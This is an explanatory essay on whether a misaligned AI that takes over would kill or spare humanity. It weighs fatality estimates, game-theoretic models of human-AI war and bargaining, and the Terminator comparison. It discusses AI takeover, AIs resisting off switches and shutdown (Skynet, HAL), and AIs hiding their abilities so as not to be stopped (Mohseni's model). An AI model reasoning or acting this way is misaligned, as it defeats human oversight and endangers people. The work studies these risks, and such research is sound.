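Yudkowsky and Soares's main reply is that most kinds of slight concern for people would do them little good. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the online supplement to their book, describes an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish within a limit on energy use, until someone wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them.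 Or it might move everyone into a computer simulation, where the first person to master the system would become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these examples to illustrate the many ways of caring about people, not as predictions.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore consider slight concern of the right kind nearly as hard to instil as full alignment. Developers would have to make the AI care about people flourishing in ways that those people would endorse, which is equally difficult whether the AI then devotes a billionth of its resources to the goal or all of them. An AI's other preferences could also distort its concern. People who love nature might still remove parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might likewise want to change them. Yudkowsky and Soares do not demand perfection, however, and accept in *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*,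 also in the supplement, that skilled designers could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error.

Christiano thinks this makes the target look much narrower than it is. If humans wanted to help a weaker species that could talk, they would ask what it wanted. They would learn that it did not want to die, and they could act on that without a complete theory of its welfare. Soares answered that creatures with inconsistent preferences might agree to each of a series of changes and reach an outcome they would never have chosen. Even so, the discussion made him somewhat more inclined to think that a misaligned AI might keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

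Most of the supplement's examples, like its comparison with egg farming, also leave people alive but badly off. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post worried more about AIs that cared about humans in the wrong way and gave them lives worse than death.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, raised a different doubt. He expected an AI's idea of kindness to change as the AI became more powerful and thought harder about its values. It might conclude that it had no reason to favour existing people over other beings it could create. Habryka suspected that he might reach a similar conclusion. Christiano replied that this was a claim about how reflection changes people's values, and that most people would not expect reflection to make them willing to replace everyone alive.

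An AI that did not care about people might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. For example, it might one day meet aliens who valued living humans. Another proposal relies on acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each predict what the other would do and act as though they had made a deal. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, applied this to the many branches of reality that exist on some interpretations of quantum physics. Humans who survived in other branches could simulate AIs that had just taken over, and give planets to those that spared their humans. An AI that could not tell whether it was in such a simulation would then have a reason to leave people alone. Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Soares, in *Decision theory does not imply that we get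 to have nice things* (2022), had already argued that an AI would trade only to get more of what it wanted. He told Matolcsi that the humans most like us, who would most want to rescue us, would mostly have died in the same way, while more distant civilisations would have countless other doomed species to rescue. He finds it plausible that an AI would scan people's brains and sell the scans to aliens, but he thinks most people would regard that as dying.

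### Why an AI might kill people even if it cared a little

Christiano thought an AI might care nothing about people and kill them for resources. But he considered three other causes of mass death more likely, and put war between AIs first.

An AI with rivals could lose far more by waiting a month than a secure AI would. Suppose that two AIs control equal industries that double in size every week, and that one of them pauses for 30 days to protect the human habitat. Its rival's industry doubles just over four times and ends up nearly 20 times as large. The cautious AI's share of their combined industry falls from a half to about 5%. It could lose nearly everything it hoped to win, whereas a secure AI would lose one part in 66 billion from the same delay. An AI with rivals might therefore decide not to wait, even if it cared about people a million times more than Christiano's argument requires.

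His second cause was a takeover by a fairly weak AI. Such an AI might threaten mass killing to make governments back down, and then carry out the threat. Killing people might also be its only reliable way to stop them from fighting back. By contrast, Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could devote much less than a trillionth of its resources to security and still keep the chance of humans causing it serious trouble below one in a billion.

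Christiano's third cause was an AI with preferences that conflict with human survival. It might want to turn Earth in particular into a data centre, or it might be hostile to humans. It might also be impatient, whereas the calculation about galaxies assumes that an AI cares as much about the distant future as about next week. If it discounted the future by 3% a year, as an economist might, it would lose about 0.25% of everything it valued by waiting a month. That is more than 100 million times the loss to a perfectly patient AI, so slight concern for people would no longer be enough to protect them.

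In the first two cases, the AI kills people because a rival could overtake it or because people could still defeat it. Its motive is instrumental, as in much of Soares's argument, but indifference no longer explains the deaths. An AI mildly fond of people might do the same, just as governments at war have killed civilians they would have preferred to spare. The danger then depends on how evenly matched the two sides are. A contest between near equals could also be long and visible, unlike the sudden attack Yudkowsky expects.

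Soares replied that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, war between AIs is less likely to kill people. But the winner would be secure and could spare people while giving up very little. Its attitude to people would therefore matter more, and Christiano's argument about slight concern would apply in full.

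### Greenblatt's estimate

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25% chance of human extinction. He also estimated that about 50% of people would die, averaging over all the ways a takeover might go, weighted by their probabilities. He counts people as dead if an AI alters their minds so much, without their informed consent, that they effectively become someone else, but not if they willingly become digital copies. He described the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

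He considered three causes of death:

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Chance that many or most people die | Expected share of people killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% | about 30% |
| AIs that actively want to kill people or transform them | 4% | 8% | no separate figure |
| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | 5%, if expansion does not cause extinction | no separate figure | 25%, if expansion does not cause extinction |

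The chances of many deaths include the chances of extinction.

The figures for industrial expansion depend most directly on the argument about cost. Greenblatt thought that keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and cost well under a billionth of its long-run resources. He gave an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to do so, either because they cared or because someone else would reward them. He then allowed a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or never got round to something so minor. This gives

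0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough to protect people. He also gave about a 30% chance that AIs would care much more, giving people a weight of over a thousandth. This reduced the chance of failure from 20% to 15% and raised the result to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. Some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all, which helps a little more. That left about a 25% chance that expansion would kill a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it would kill everyone.

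Greenblatt combined the three causes informally. If they are treated as independent, the chance that none of them causes extinction is

0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 0.78.

The chance of extinction is then about 22%, which he rounded up to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he estimated that about 35% of people would die. His total for expected deaths is therefore

0.25 + (0.75 × 0.35) ≈ 0.51.

The arithmetic is correct, but all of its inputs are judgment calls. Nobody has measured how often misaligned AIs care slightly about people, and Greenblatt said he ran out of time to discuss in detail why they might.

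The 85% matters most in the estimate. One reader who liked the estimate's structure put the chance of slight concern at no more than 10–15%. As an example of such concern, he described an AI that loses one unit of value for each living person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses for its own purposes. It would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people, so it would give up the solar system to avoid that, but not the rest of the universe. He put the chance that training would produce preferences like these at only about 1%. He thought that developers who managed to make an AI care about real people would probably have prevented the takeover as well. Most of his 10–15% came from possible dealings with aliens.

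If the chance that an AI has any motive to spare people is 12% instead of 85%, the chance that it has one and that it is strong enough falls to about 10%. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with complete power and no such motive would kill everyone, so the chance of extinction would rise to nearly 90%. Changing how long sparing people would delay an AI has much less effect. With a delay of a year instead of a month, the AI would still lose only about two ten-billionths of the reachable universe, and most AIs that cared about people at all would still accept that.

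If an AI has no serious rivals, the disagreement is almost entirely about its psychology. Yudkowsky puts the sunlight at stake at less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so he and Christiano agree that an AI would give up little by sparing humanity. They disagree about whether it would care about people at all, and whether it would care in a way that kept them alive. Habryka's doubt about reflection and the question of whether an AI would be impatient are also about psychology. The main dispute about how much an AI would lose concerns competition, because a delay that is trivial for a secure AI could be ruinous for one in a race. Whether such a race happens depends on how quickly one AI pulls ahead, not on the AIs' motives.

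### Levin's higher estimate

In a 2026 response to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin, another writer on AI, expected about 89% of people to die if AI took over. He thinks people would resist, making a partial massacre unlikely, and he relies more on this argument than on the AI's lack of concern.

He argues that if people saw that an AI's industry was about to boil the oceans, they would fight desperately to stop it. They would either defeat the AI before it became too strong or give it a reason to exterminate them. For billions to die as a side effect while the rest survived, the AI would need a peculiar degree of concern, enough to take control without killing people, even if that was harder, but not enough to avoid killing billions afterwards.

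Levin also expects human defences to fail all at once. Hospitals keep deaths in an epidemic low until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it is beaten. He compares the likely outcomes to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill around a third or a half of the passengers.

Levin's point about resistance is good, and Greenblatt gives it little attention in his estimate for industrial expansion. The comparison with airliners is less convincing, because a crash puts everyone on board through the same impact within seconds, while people in a war or an epidemic are spread across the world and face different dangers. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population, the kind of outcome Levin considers rare.

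He also doubts that a misaligned AI would weigh gains and losses as carefully as Christiano's argument supposes. In his view, when current AI models defy people, they have usually become confused or adopted a malicious persona. He imagines an AI whose physics experiment upsets its whole understanding of the world, and which then sets out to kill everyone even at great risk to itself. Such an AI might ignore how little it would lose by sparing people, but it might also be easier to defeat.

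Levin's 89% depends partly on what counts as a takeover. He gave a 29% chance that AI would kill everyone or leave only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions, an 8% chance that it would kill between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it would kill fewer than 1%. These figures cover all futures, including those without a takeover. He does not show how he got from them to 89%, but the number comes out if only the first two groups count as takeovers and half of humanity dies in the second:

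(0.29 + 0.08 × 0.5) / (0.29 + 0.08) ≈ 0.89.

This reading excludes takeovers that kill hardly anyone. Greenblatt's definition includes them, since it requires only that misaligned AIs seize effectively all power. If 10 of Levin's 63 percentage points were takeovers that killed almost no one, his figure for expected deaths would fall to about 70%.

Greenblatt and Levin agree that the difference between their estimates should not greatly affect what people do about AI. Christiano took a similar view, because he found the chance of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10% or 90%. Carl Shulman, who agreed with almost all of Christiano's reply to Soares, thought the numbers mattered because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. He thought a confident prediction that everyone will die could therefore mislead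 people if it is wrong, and compared it to climate activists claiming that a missed emissions target would soon kill every human. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone.

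## Models of trade and war between humans and AI

Christiano and Levin thought that an AI might kill people because people could still fight back. But most disputes end without a war, even between countries that hate each other, because both sides would lose things they would rather keep. Even an indifferent AI would face such losses if it fought. Political scientists and economists have models of when rational opponents fight and when they make a deal, and several researchers have applied these models to AI.

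### Why rational opponents usually make a deal

The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that however a war ends, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome beforehand and skip the fighting. Explaining a war between rational opponents therefore requires explaining what stopped them from agreeing.

Suppose two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum, with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

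More generally, let everything in dispute add up to 1, let p be side A's chance of winning a war, and let c_A and c_B be the costs of fighting to each side. Side A expects to get p − c_A from a war, so it will accept any larger share. Side B expects 1 − p − c_B, so it will let A have anything up to p + c_B. Both sides prefer peace if A's share is between

p − c_A and p + c_B.

The gap between these limits is c_A + c_B, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. The result assumes that neither side likes risk for its own sake and that they can divide what they are fighting over. Fearon thought they usually could, since they can add side payments or link one dispute to another.

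Fearon (1995) found two main reasons why rational opponents might fight. They may disagree about who would win, because each has information that it wants to hide or distort. Or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, which he called a commitment problem. Powell (2006) later argued that wars over things that can't be divided are also commitment problems.

The formula has no term for how the two sides feel about each other, so it applies equally well to an indifferent AI, as long as the AI wants something people have and would lose something by fighting them.

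In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applied the model to AI with broadly human abilities. He assumed that the AI's goals would conflict with people's and that it could anticipate their actions. He left out much more powerful systems because they would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants when they step on an anthill. His analysis therefore covers a period before superintelligence exists, or before it has gained much physical power.

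AIs would not need a government to fight such a war. Goldstein imagines them starting with strikes against the companies that use their labour, and later pooling money and forming police forces to protect one another. He also notes that most wars today are civil wars, in which at least one side has no state.

### When the two sides disagree about who would win

Suppose that fighting would cost each side 0.1 and that everyone puts the AI's chance of winning at 0.7. The AI will accept any share above 0.6 and humans will concede up to 0.8, so a deal is easy to find. Now suppose that the AI puts its own chance at 0.95, while humans still put it at 0.7. The AI demands at least

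0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85,

and humans concede at most

0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

No share satisfies both sides, so they fight. Their estimates of the AI's chance of winning differ by 0.25, which is more than the combined cost of fighting, 0.2. If fighting had cost each side 0.15 instead, they could have agreed on any share between 0.8 and 0.85. Disagreement leads to war only when both sides are optimistic. If humans thought the AI had a 0.95 chance of winning and the AI thought it had a 0.7 chance, humans would concede everything and the AI would settle for much less.

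Goldstein expects humans and AI to disagree widely about their chances in a war because AI is hard to assess. A score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of winning a war. Nobody has fought an AI before, biological weapons would not damage a data centre, and researchers have little insight into how AI systems will pursue their goals. These are good reasons for uncertainty, but two sides facing the same uncertainty might still make the same estimate.

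His better reason for expecting optimism on the human side is that many people may assume AIs will always be docile, and so put their own chance of victory at 100%. In the example, such people would concede at most 0.1, and an AI that gave itself more than a 20% chance of winning would rather fight than accept that.

That would be a human error, though, and Fearon wanted to explain wars between fully rational opponents. He argued that such opponents would agree about the odds if they had the same information, so they can only keep disagreeing if at least one of them knows something the other doesn't. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan knew far more about both armies, but if it had announced how good its forces were, the Russians would have had no reason to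 believe it. An AI that had found a way to shut down a country's electricity might have the same problem. It might have to reveal the method to prove that it worked, and people could then repair the weakness.

### Why growing power gives both sides a reason to strike first

Even if the two sides agree about the odds, they may fight because the odds are about to change. Suppose that they divide the same resources this year and again next year, and that a war this year would settle both divisions. Fighting costs each side 0.1, and everyone agrees that the AI would have a 0.3 chance of winning now and a 0.9 chance next year. If humans attack now, they can expect

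0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3.

If the humans wait, the AI will be able to get 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 next year by fighting, so it will leave them at most 0.2. Even if it gave them everything this year, they would end up with no more than 1.2, which is less than they would get by attacking.

A plan that gave humans 1.4 and the AI 0.6 over the two years would be better for both sides than a war this year, from which the AI expects only 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. But the AI would have to accept 0.6 next year, when it could get 0.8 by breaking its promise. Humans can foresee this, so they have no reason to trust the plan.

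The AI can foresee the human attack, too. It would rather wait until it was stronger, but if humans are about to attack, it may do better by attacking first. Suppose that striking first adds 0.1 to a side's chance of winning. The AI then has a 0.4 chance of winning if it strikes first and a 0.2 chance if humans do. Humans know this, which gives them even more reason to hurry. The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" could by itself push two rational sides into war. Powell disputed this, as Fearon notes. In this example, though, the AI has reason to fear an attack, because the coming shift in power means that humans would gain by attacking.

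Steps one side takes to protect itself can also make the other less safe, which political scientists call a security dilemma. People would feel safer with a reliable off switch, but the AI would have reason to resist one, as Skynet does in the films. If an AI copied itself onto other computers, it would be safer from shutdown, but people would be more alarmed. Goldstein thinks bargains over off switches would be especially hard to strike, because the bargain changes who would win the next dispute. The same is true of bargains over whether an AI may improve itself, because even a little self-improvement would shift power slightly.

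Gradual shifts in power are less dangerous than sudden ones, because the two sides may be able to adjust their bargain. Goldstein worries that AI will gain power in jumps, either because new abilities appear suddenly during training or because AI systems begin to improve themselves. Rendall and colleagues describe similar fears between rival governments. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to attack in a crisis.

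Halting AI development would be milder than war, but it raises the same problem of trust. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, the philosopher Aydin Mohseni (2026) modelled people who can stop an AI from becoming more capable and independent. They may do so even when continuing could benefit both sides, because the AI can't promise to share the gains once it is stronger. In one set of calculations, this happened in 65% of cases when the AI gave no weight to people's interests and in 86% when it gave them considerable weight. The figure was higher because an AI that cares about people offers them better terms at the start, so they have more to lose later. The problem disappeared only when the AI's concern for people was almost complete.

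People would also need to know when to stop an AI. Mohseni showed that if people would stop any AI they knew to be highly capable, every such AI that wanted to avoid being stopped would have reason to hide its abilities, provided that hiding them took little effort and was hard to detect. This applies to well-meaning AIs as well as dangerous ones. Fear of a power shift can therefore make it harder to judge who would win a war.

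If a war did start, it could still stop short of extinction. Goldstein describes a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both limit the fighting and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets 0 and its opponent gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by showing restraint only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Human armies often rely on obvious limits that apply to both sides, such as a coastline or the taboo on nuclear weapons. But AIs might have no civilians, so the two sides couldn't agree to spare each other's, and the AIs' data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, such as Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

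### How property and contracts could change the payoffs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), Peter Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein propose another way to make war less attractive. They argue that existing law makes conflict more likely. An AI is the property of a company, which would gladly replace a system that shared 40% of the company's goals with one that shared 80%. The AI has reason to resist, which gives the company, and perhaps the government, more reason to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace.

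They doubt that threats of punishment would help, because the AI already expects people to switch it off. They also see little use in giving AI only a right not to be switched off. People could not credibly promise to respect that right as AI became more capable, and it would help AIs only by making people worse off.

They propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. A contract in which humans and AIs agreed not to destroy each other would be worthless, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue. But courts could enforce many smaller contracts. For example, people might give an AI computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. Both sides would gain from each exchange, and a side that destroyed its partner would lose all future exchanges.

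The invented payoffs below illustrate how this could work. Each number is what one side receives, and both sides face the same choice.

| This side's choice | The other side stays peaceful | The other side attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Stay peaceful, without trade | 3 | 0 |
| Stay peaceful, with trade | 6 | 0 |
| Attack | 5 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If future trade is worth 3 to each side, staying peaceful becomes the better response to a peaceful partner. Attacking is still the better response to an attack, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Britain and Germany, for example, traded heavily before they went to war in 1914.

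The proposal also has a difficulty that Goldstein's own paper helps to explain. Trading computing power to an AI makes it stronger, so each contract may shift power slightly toward the AI. An AI that expected to outgrow its human partners would also put less value on future trade with them.

Salib and Goldstein think people could have something to sell for longer than many expect, because of comparative advantage. Even if AIs were better at every task, their time might be so valuable elsewhere that they would gain by leaving some work to people. But as Mohseni notes, Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans".

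### Thompson's superintelligent tax collector

The economist Henry Thompson (2025, revised June 2026) applies similar reasoning to a much stronger AI in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*. The AI in his paper is indifferent to people and wants zinc to make paperclips. People own the zinc, and Thompson removes their protections one at a time.

He begins with an AI that governments can still punish. If they would rather punish a theft than put up with it, the threat is credible and the AI buys the zinc. He then supposes that the AI is too strong to punish but has rivals, and that people can move to a rival's territory. The AI then takes only part of the zinc, because taking everything would drive its suppliers away.

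Next, Thompson supposes that the AI has no rivals and people have nowhere to go. It might still leave them enough to keep them working, much as an autocrat may tax his subjects every year instead of robbing them once. Let S be what the AI gets by seizing everything this year, and T what it gets each year from taxes. Let s be what it can seize in each later year once people have lost everything and have little reason to produce more. If the AI values next year's zinc at a fraction δ of this year's, it prefers taxes when

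δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

With S = 10, T = 4 and s = 1, the condition is δ ≥ 6/9, so the AI taxes people if it values next year's zinc at least two-thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software with backups has no natural lifespan. He warns that making an AI short-sighted in the hope of making it safer might instead encourage it to seize everything at once.

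Finally, Thompson considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could refuse to produce more than they need to live on, since the AI cannot steal zinc they have not yet mined. To get more, the AI would have to pay in advance, which it would do if it was patient enough to wait for delivery. He concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can neither punish nor escape the AI, and that the AI is short-sighted.

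An AI takeover without extinction could still leave people in a terrible position. Thompson says his argument about taxes also applies to slavery. A patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output.

The result about taxes depends on s being smaller than T. Thompson assumes that the AI would get less zinc after robbing people, because they would have less reason to mine it. But suppose the AI could mine 5 a year with its own machines. It would then receive 10 this year and 5 in every later year, compared with 4 a year from taxes. Seizing everything would be better for the AI however much it valued the future, and a more patient AI would gain more from replacing people.

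Thompson expects the AI to rely on human miners because of comparative advantage. The AI might have better uses for its computing power than mining, such as designing tiny machines or planning interstellar projects. This argument works only while computing power is scarce compared with the resources that people use. The economics writer Noah Smith also argues from comparative advantage, but he allows for an exception that Mohseni discusses. If an AI can turn energy into more computing power, it might gain by starving people and using the energy itself.

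Thompson's AI also wants only what people produce, whereas Soares's argument is about the land and sunlight that people need. People who mined just enough zinc for themselves would still live on land that an AI might want for solar panels.

### What happens when the AI stops needing people

Mohseni's November 2026 paper is about an AI that gradually becomes able to do without people. He asks when exchange can leave people better off than they were before AI, even if the AI does not care about them. There is one unit of resources to divide, and three quantities decide the answer:

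- θ is the AI's independence, the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. At 0 it depends on people completely, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all.
- x̄ is the share of resources that people must receive to sustain the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI uses.
- x_h is the share that would leave people as well off as they were before AI. It can be well below 1, because AI makes the resources that people keep more productive.

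Suppose that the AI leaves people a share x that is at least x̄. It keeps 1 − x and uses this at full productivity. If it does without people, it keeps everything but produces only θ. It therefore gains from the partnership only if 1 − x is greater than θ, which means that x must be less than 1 − θ. People gain only if x is greater than x_h. A share that benefits both sides exists only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

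In Mohseni's calculations, an x_h of 0.25 means AI has made the resources humans hold four times as productive. If x̄ is 0.1, the larger of the two values is 0.25, so θ must be below 0.75.

At θ = 0.6, the AI would give up as much as 0.4 of the resources, and any share between 0.25 and 0.4 would benefit both sides. At θ = 0.8, it would give up at most 0.2, which is enough to keep people working but would leave them worse off than before AI. People are therefore in much the same position as Thompson's taxpayers when θ is between 0.75 and 0.9. Above 0.9, the AI would do better alone.

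A value below 0.75 doesn't guarantee people a good deal. An AI with a much stronger bargaining position might give them little more than the 0.1 they need to keep working. Under Mohseni's formula for human welfare, that would leave them about half as well off as before AI. He tested 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A mutually beneficial share existed in 62% of them, but the bargain left both sides better off in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose, so they don't measure how likely a good outcome is.

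The AI's capability does not appear in the condition because it increases what the AI could produce alone and what it could produce with human help in the same proportion. A superintelligence might therefore still bargain with people if it depended on them to run its power plants, while a less capable AI that could run the plants itself might not.

People would also have leverage if they could damage the AI. When θ = 1, an uncaring AI would leave people as well off as before only if they could destroy a large enough fraction of its output, which in the example is more than a quarter. This is Thompson's case of credible punishment, and Mohseni expects it to become rarer as AI grows more productive.

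His model also limits the protection people could get from rival AIs, since competition can raise the human share to 1 − θ but no higher. If no AI needs people, none has a reason to compete for them, so Thompson's escape route would help little.

Thompson and Mohseni agree that an uncaring AI may treat people tolerably while it needs their output. Thompson's AI needs that output in all four of his main cases, but Mohseni's may stop needing it. At the end of his paper, Thompson briefly discusses a self-sufficient AI, which he says would have little reason to steal but might harm people through pollution. He says people could perhaps pay it to stop, but it is hard to see what they would pay with, since the AI would not need anything they made and could take their land if it wanted it.

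Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that AI will become more independent of humans as it becomes more capable. He accepts that people might keep finding new tasks that AI needs them to do. He recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power behind AI still depends on humans. His biological parallel is *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way of doing their work.

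### Whether an independent AI would have a reason to harm people

An AI's independence from humans could also make people safer. Matthew Barnett, whose 2024 essay on freedom for AIs Mohseni cites, argued that an AI has less reason to harm humans once it no longer needs them. An AI that relies on human power stations has to worry about who controls them. If it had its own stations, it could ignore people and might not want anything they had.

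Mohseni agrees with Barnett that an AI with no use for people would still leave them as well off as before if it could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. But an AI could harm people without attacking them, for example by outbidding them for land, energy and materials. He also thinks people may want the power to correct an AI, and even an AI with modest goals might resist that. Barnett's argument is therefore strongest for an AI whose goals need few resources, and weakest for one with the open-ended goals that Soares expects.

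Once an AI is fully independent and people can no longer hurt it, it would leave them enough resources only if it cared about them. Mohseni finds that its concern for people may have to be almost complete, which seems to contradict Christiano's view that a tiny amount might be enough. The difference comes largely from their assumptions about resources. If people need a fixed quarter of everything, an AI gives up more and more by leaving them that quarter as it becomes more productive. Christiano is thinking of an AI with access to galaxies, where people's needs would be a minute share of the total. Mohseni agrees that the AI's concern need not be almost complete if people's own productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability.

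### Conflict without hatred

These models show that an AI would not have to hate people to fight them, but they do not show how likely a war is. Nobody knows what each side would lose by fighting, the odds of winning or how independent AI will become. Goldstein's conclusions also hold only if the two sides are fairly evenly matched and the AI can negotiate. If it gains overwhelming power before anyone thinks of bargaining with it, his model would be little help in predicting what follows.

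Treating humanity as a single party is another simplification. If several similar groups could each supply what an AI needed, it could buy from whichever asked for least. Mohseni shows that this competition would push each group's payoff down to what it would get without a deal. In one of his examples, 5% of people control the chips and other supplies an AI depends on. Even if the AI does not care about them, they stay better off than before AI until its independence passes 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI's concern at a much lower level of independence. The small group might therefore side with the AI against other people, which a two-party model cannot represent.

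Fearon's formula can also represent hostility. He noted that war is wasteful unless the two sides enjoy fighting for its own sake. Suppose that a hostile AI and humans agree that it has a 0.7 chance of winning, and that fighting costs each side 0.1. If the AI values the harm it would do to people at 0.25, it expects

0.7 − 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.85

from a war. It therefore demands at least 0.85, exactly as the indifferent AI did when it put its chance of winning at 0.95. Humans again concede at most 0.8, and the two sides fight. Anyone who saw only the demand and the war that followed could not tell whether the AI was hostile or merely confident.

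## Whether the Terminator films describe the real concern

James Cameron's first two *Terminator* films consist mostly of chases and gunfights. The fighting does not by itself show what the machines want, but each film includes a short speech about why Skynet attacked.

In *The Terminator* (1984), Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, tells Sarah Connor that a military computer system called Skynet will start a nuclear war. He says that it got smart, "saw all people as a threat, not just the ones on the other side", and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. The journalist Matthew Yglesias quotes the speech in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies* (2022).

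In *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), the American military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence on 4 August 1997. Skynet learns faster and faster and becomes self-aware on 29 August. When its operators panic and try to switch it off, it fires missiles at Russia, by then a friendly country, because it knows that the Russian counterattack will destroy its enemies in the United States.

Neither speech mentions hatred. Skynet kills people because they endanger it, so the killing is instrumental. The films differ about who starts the conflict. As Yglesias points out, in the first film Skynet seems to decide on its own that everyone is a threat, whereas in the second people really are a threat.

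The speeches don't explain why Skynet wants to survive. Russell's coffee robot resists shutdown so that it can fetch coffee, but neither film clearly gives Skynet a comparable goal. Yglesias supposes that the military told Skynet to eliminate threats and that it counted all humans among them. The Next Web (2019) similarly assumed that Skynet's makers had programmed it to safeguard the world. But Skynet might also value survival for its own sake, as an animal does, which would fit the dialogue equally well.

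Some later films make Skynet more contemptuous. In *Terminator Genisys* (2015), it calls humanity's talk of peace a lie. Someone thinking of the whole series could reasonably remember Skynet as more malicious than it is in the first two films.

### The case against the comparison

People who warn about AI usually reject the Terminator comparison because they think it implies hatred. In March 2021, Yglesias interviewed Kelsey Piper, a journalist who covers AI risk, on the podcast The Weeds. He played a clip from the second film and asked whether the threat was real. Piper did not think AI risk looked "much like Terminator". She said science fiction had damaged work on the subject by making people imagine robots that "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and shoot everyone, which she called ridiculous. *AI risk is like Terminator; stop saying it's not* (2022), an essay by the blogger skluug,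 reproduces her answer.

The writer and podcaster Sam Harris took the same view in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018). He called it a "cartoon fear" that AIs would spontaneously become malicious and send armies of robots to attack people. Yudkowsky replied that everyone in the debate was annoyed with journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article. He said nobody sensible thought that computer chips would break the laws of physics to acquire a desire to hurt people, and that "everything here is supposed to be cause and effect."

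Harris and Yudkowsky objected to the idea of malice that appears from nowhere, and the first two films don't depict that. Harris was more cautious about how machines might behave. He allowed that "some possible path" could lead to armies of malicious robots, but said this was not the actual concern.

Dylan Matthews rejected the comparison in the headline of a Vox article, "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." Most of the article describes two scenarios by Christiano, in which people lose control of a world full of useful AI systems. According to skluug, Matthews also gets the film's plot wrong by claiming that people built Skynet to slaughter other people.

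### skluug's reply

skluug, who disclaims any relevant expertise, thinks that the honest answer to Yglesias's question was yes, apart from the time travel. Rogue AI makes a believable film plot for the same two reasons that it worries researchers. People may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals.

The essay quotes both speeches to show that Skynet acts from self-preservation. skluug suspects that critics are confusing it with the AI villain of *The Matrix*, who compares humanity to a plague in an impassioned speech. Other science fiction AIs also hate people, such as AM in the story *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream*. But in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL 9000 turns on its crew because they discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would put the ship's mission at risk. HAL illustrates instrumental convergence better than Skynet does, because the audience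 knows why HAL wants to survive.

Short statements of the worry can sound a lot like Reese's speech. In 2025, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini described the fear that AI models will find that the best way to pursue their objective is to eliminate humanity "so that we won't interfere".

skluug concedes that most of the first film is about a time-travelling cyborg assassin, which is not at all realistic, but doubts that anyone who asks about the *Terminator* comparison has that part in mind. The essay also concedes that the films barely portray superintelligence. People and machines have a broadly fair fight, and the machines never invent anything that completely outclasses human technology. For skluug, this makes the real risk "worse than Terminator", not unlike it.

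This second concession is larger than it may look, because the plot depends on Skynet losing a war, which Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would not do. Filmsite's *The Terminator (1984)* recounts the scene in which a psychologist asks Reese why Skynet had to send an assassin into the past. Reese answers, "We'd won." The human resistance had smashed Skynet's defences, and time travel was Skynet's last resort. Skynet is cleverer at the start, when it gets Russia to destroy its enemies in a nuclear war. But such a war would also kill most of the workers whom AI Impacts thinks an AI would need. The films partly deal with this by having Skynet use survivors as slave labour.

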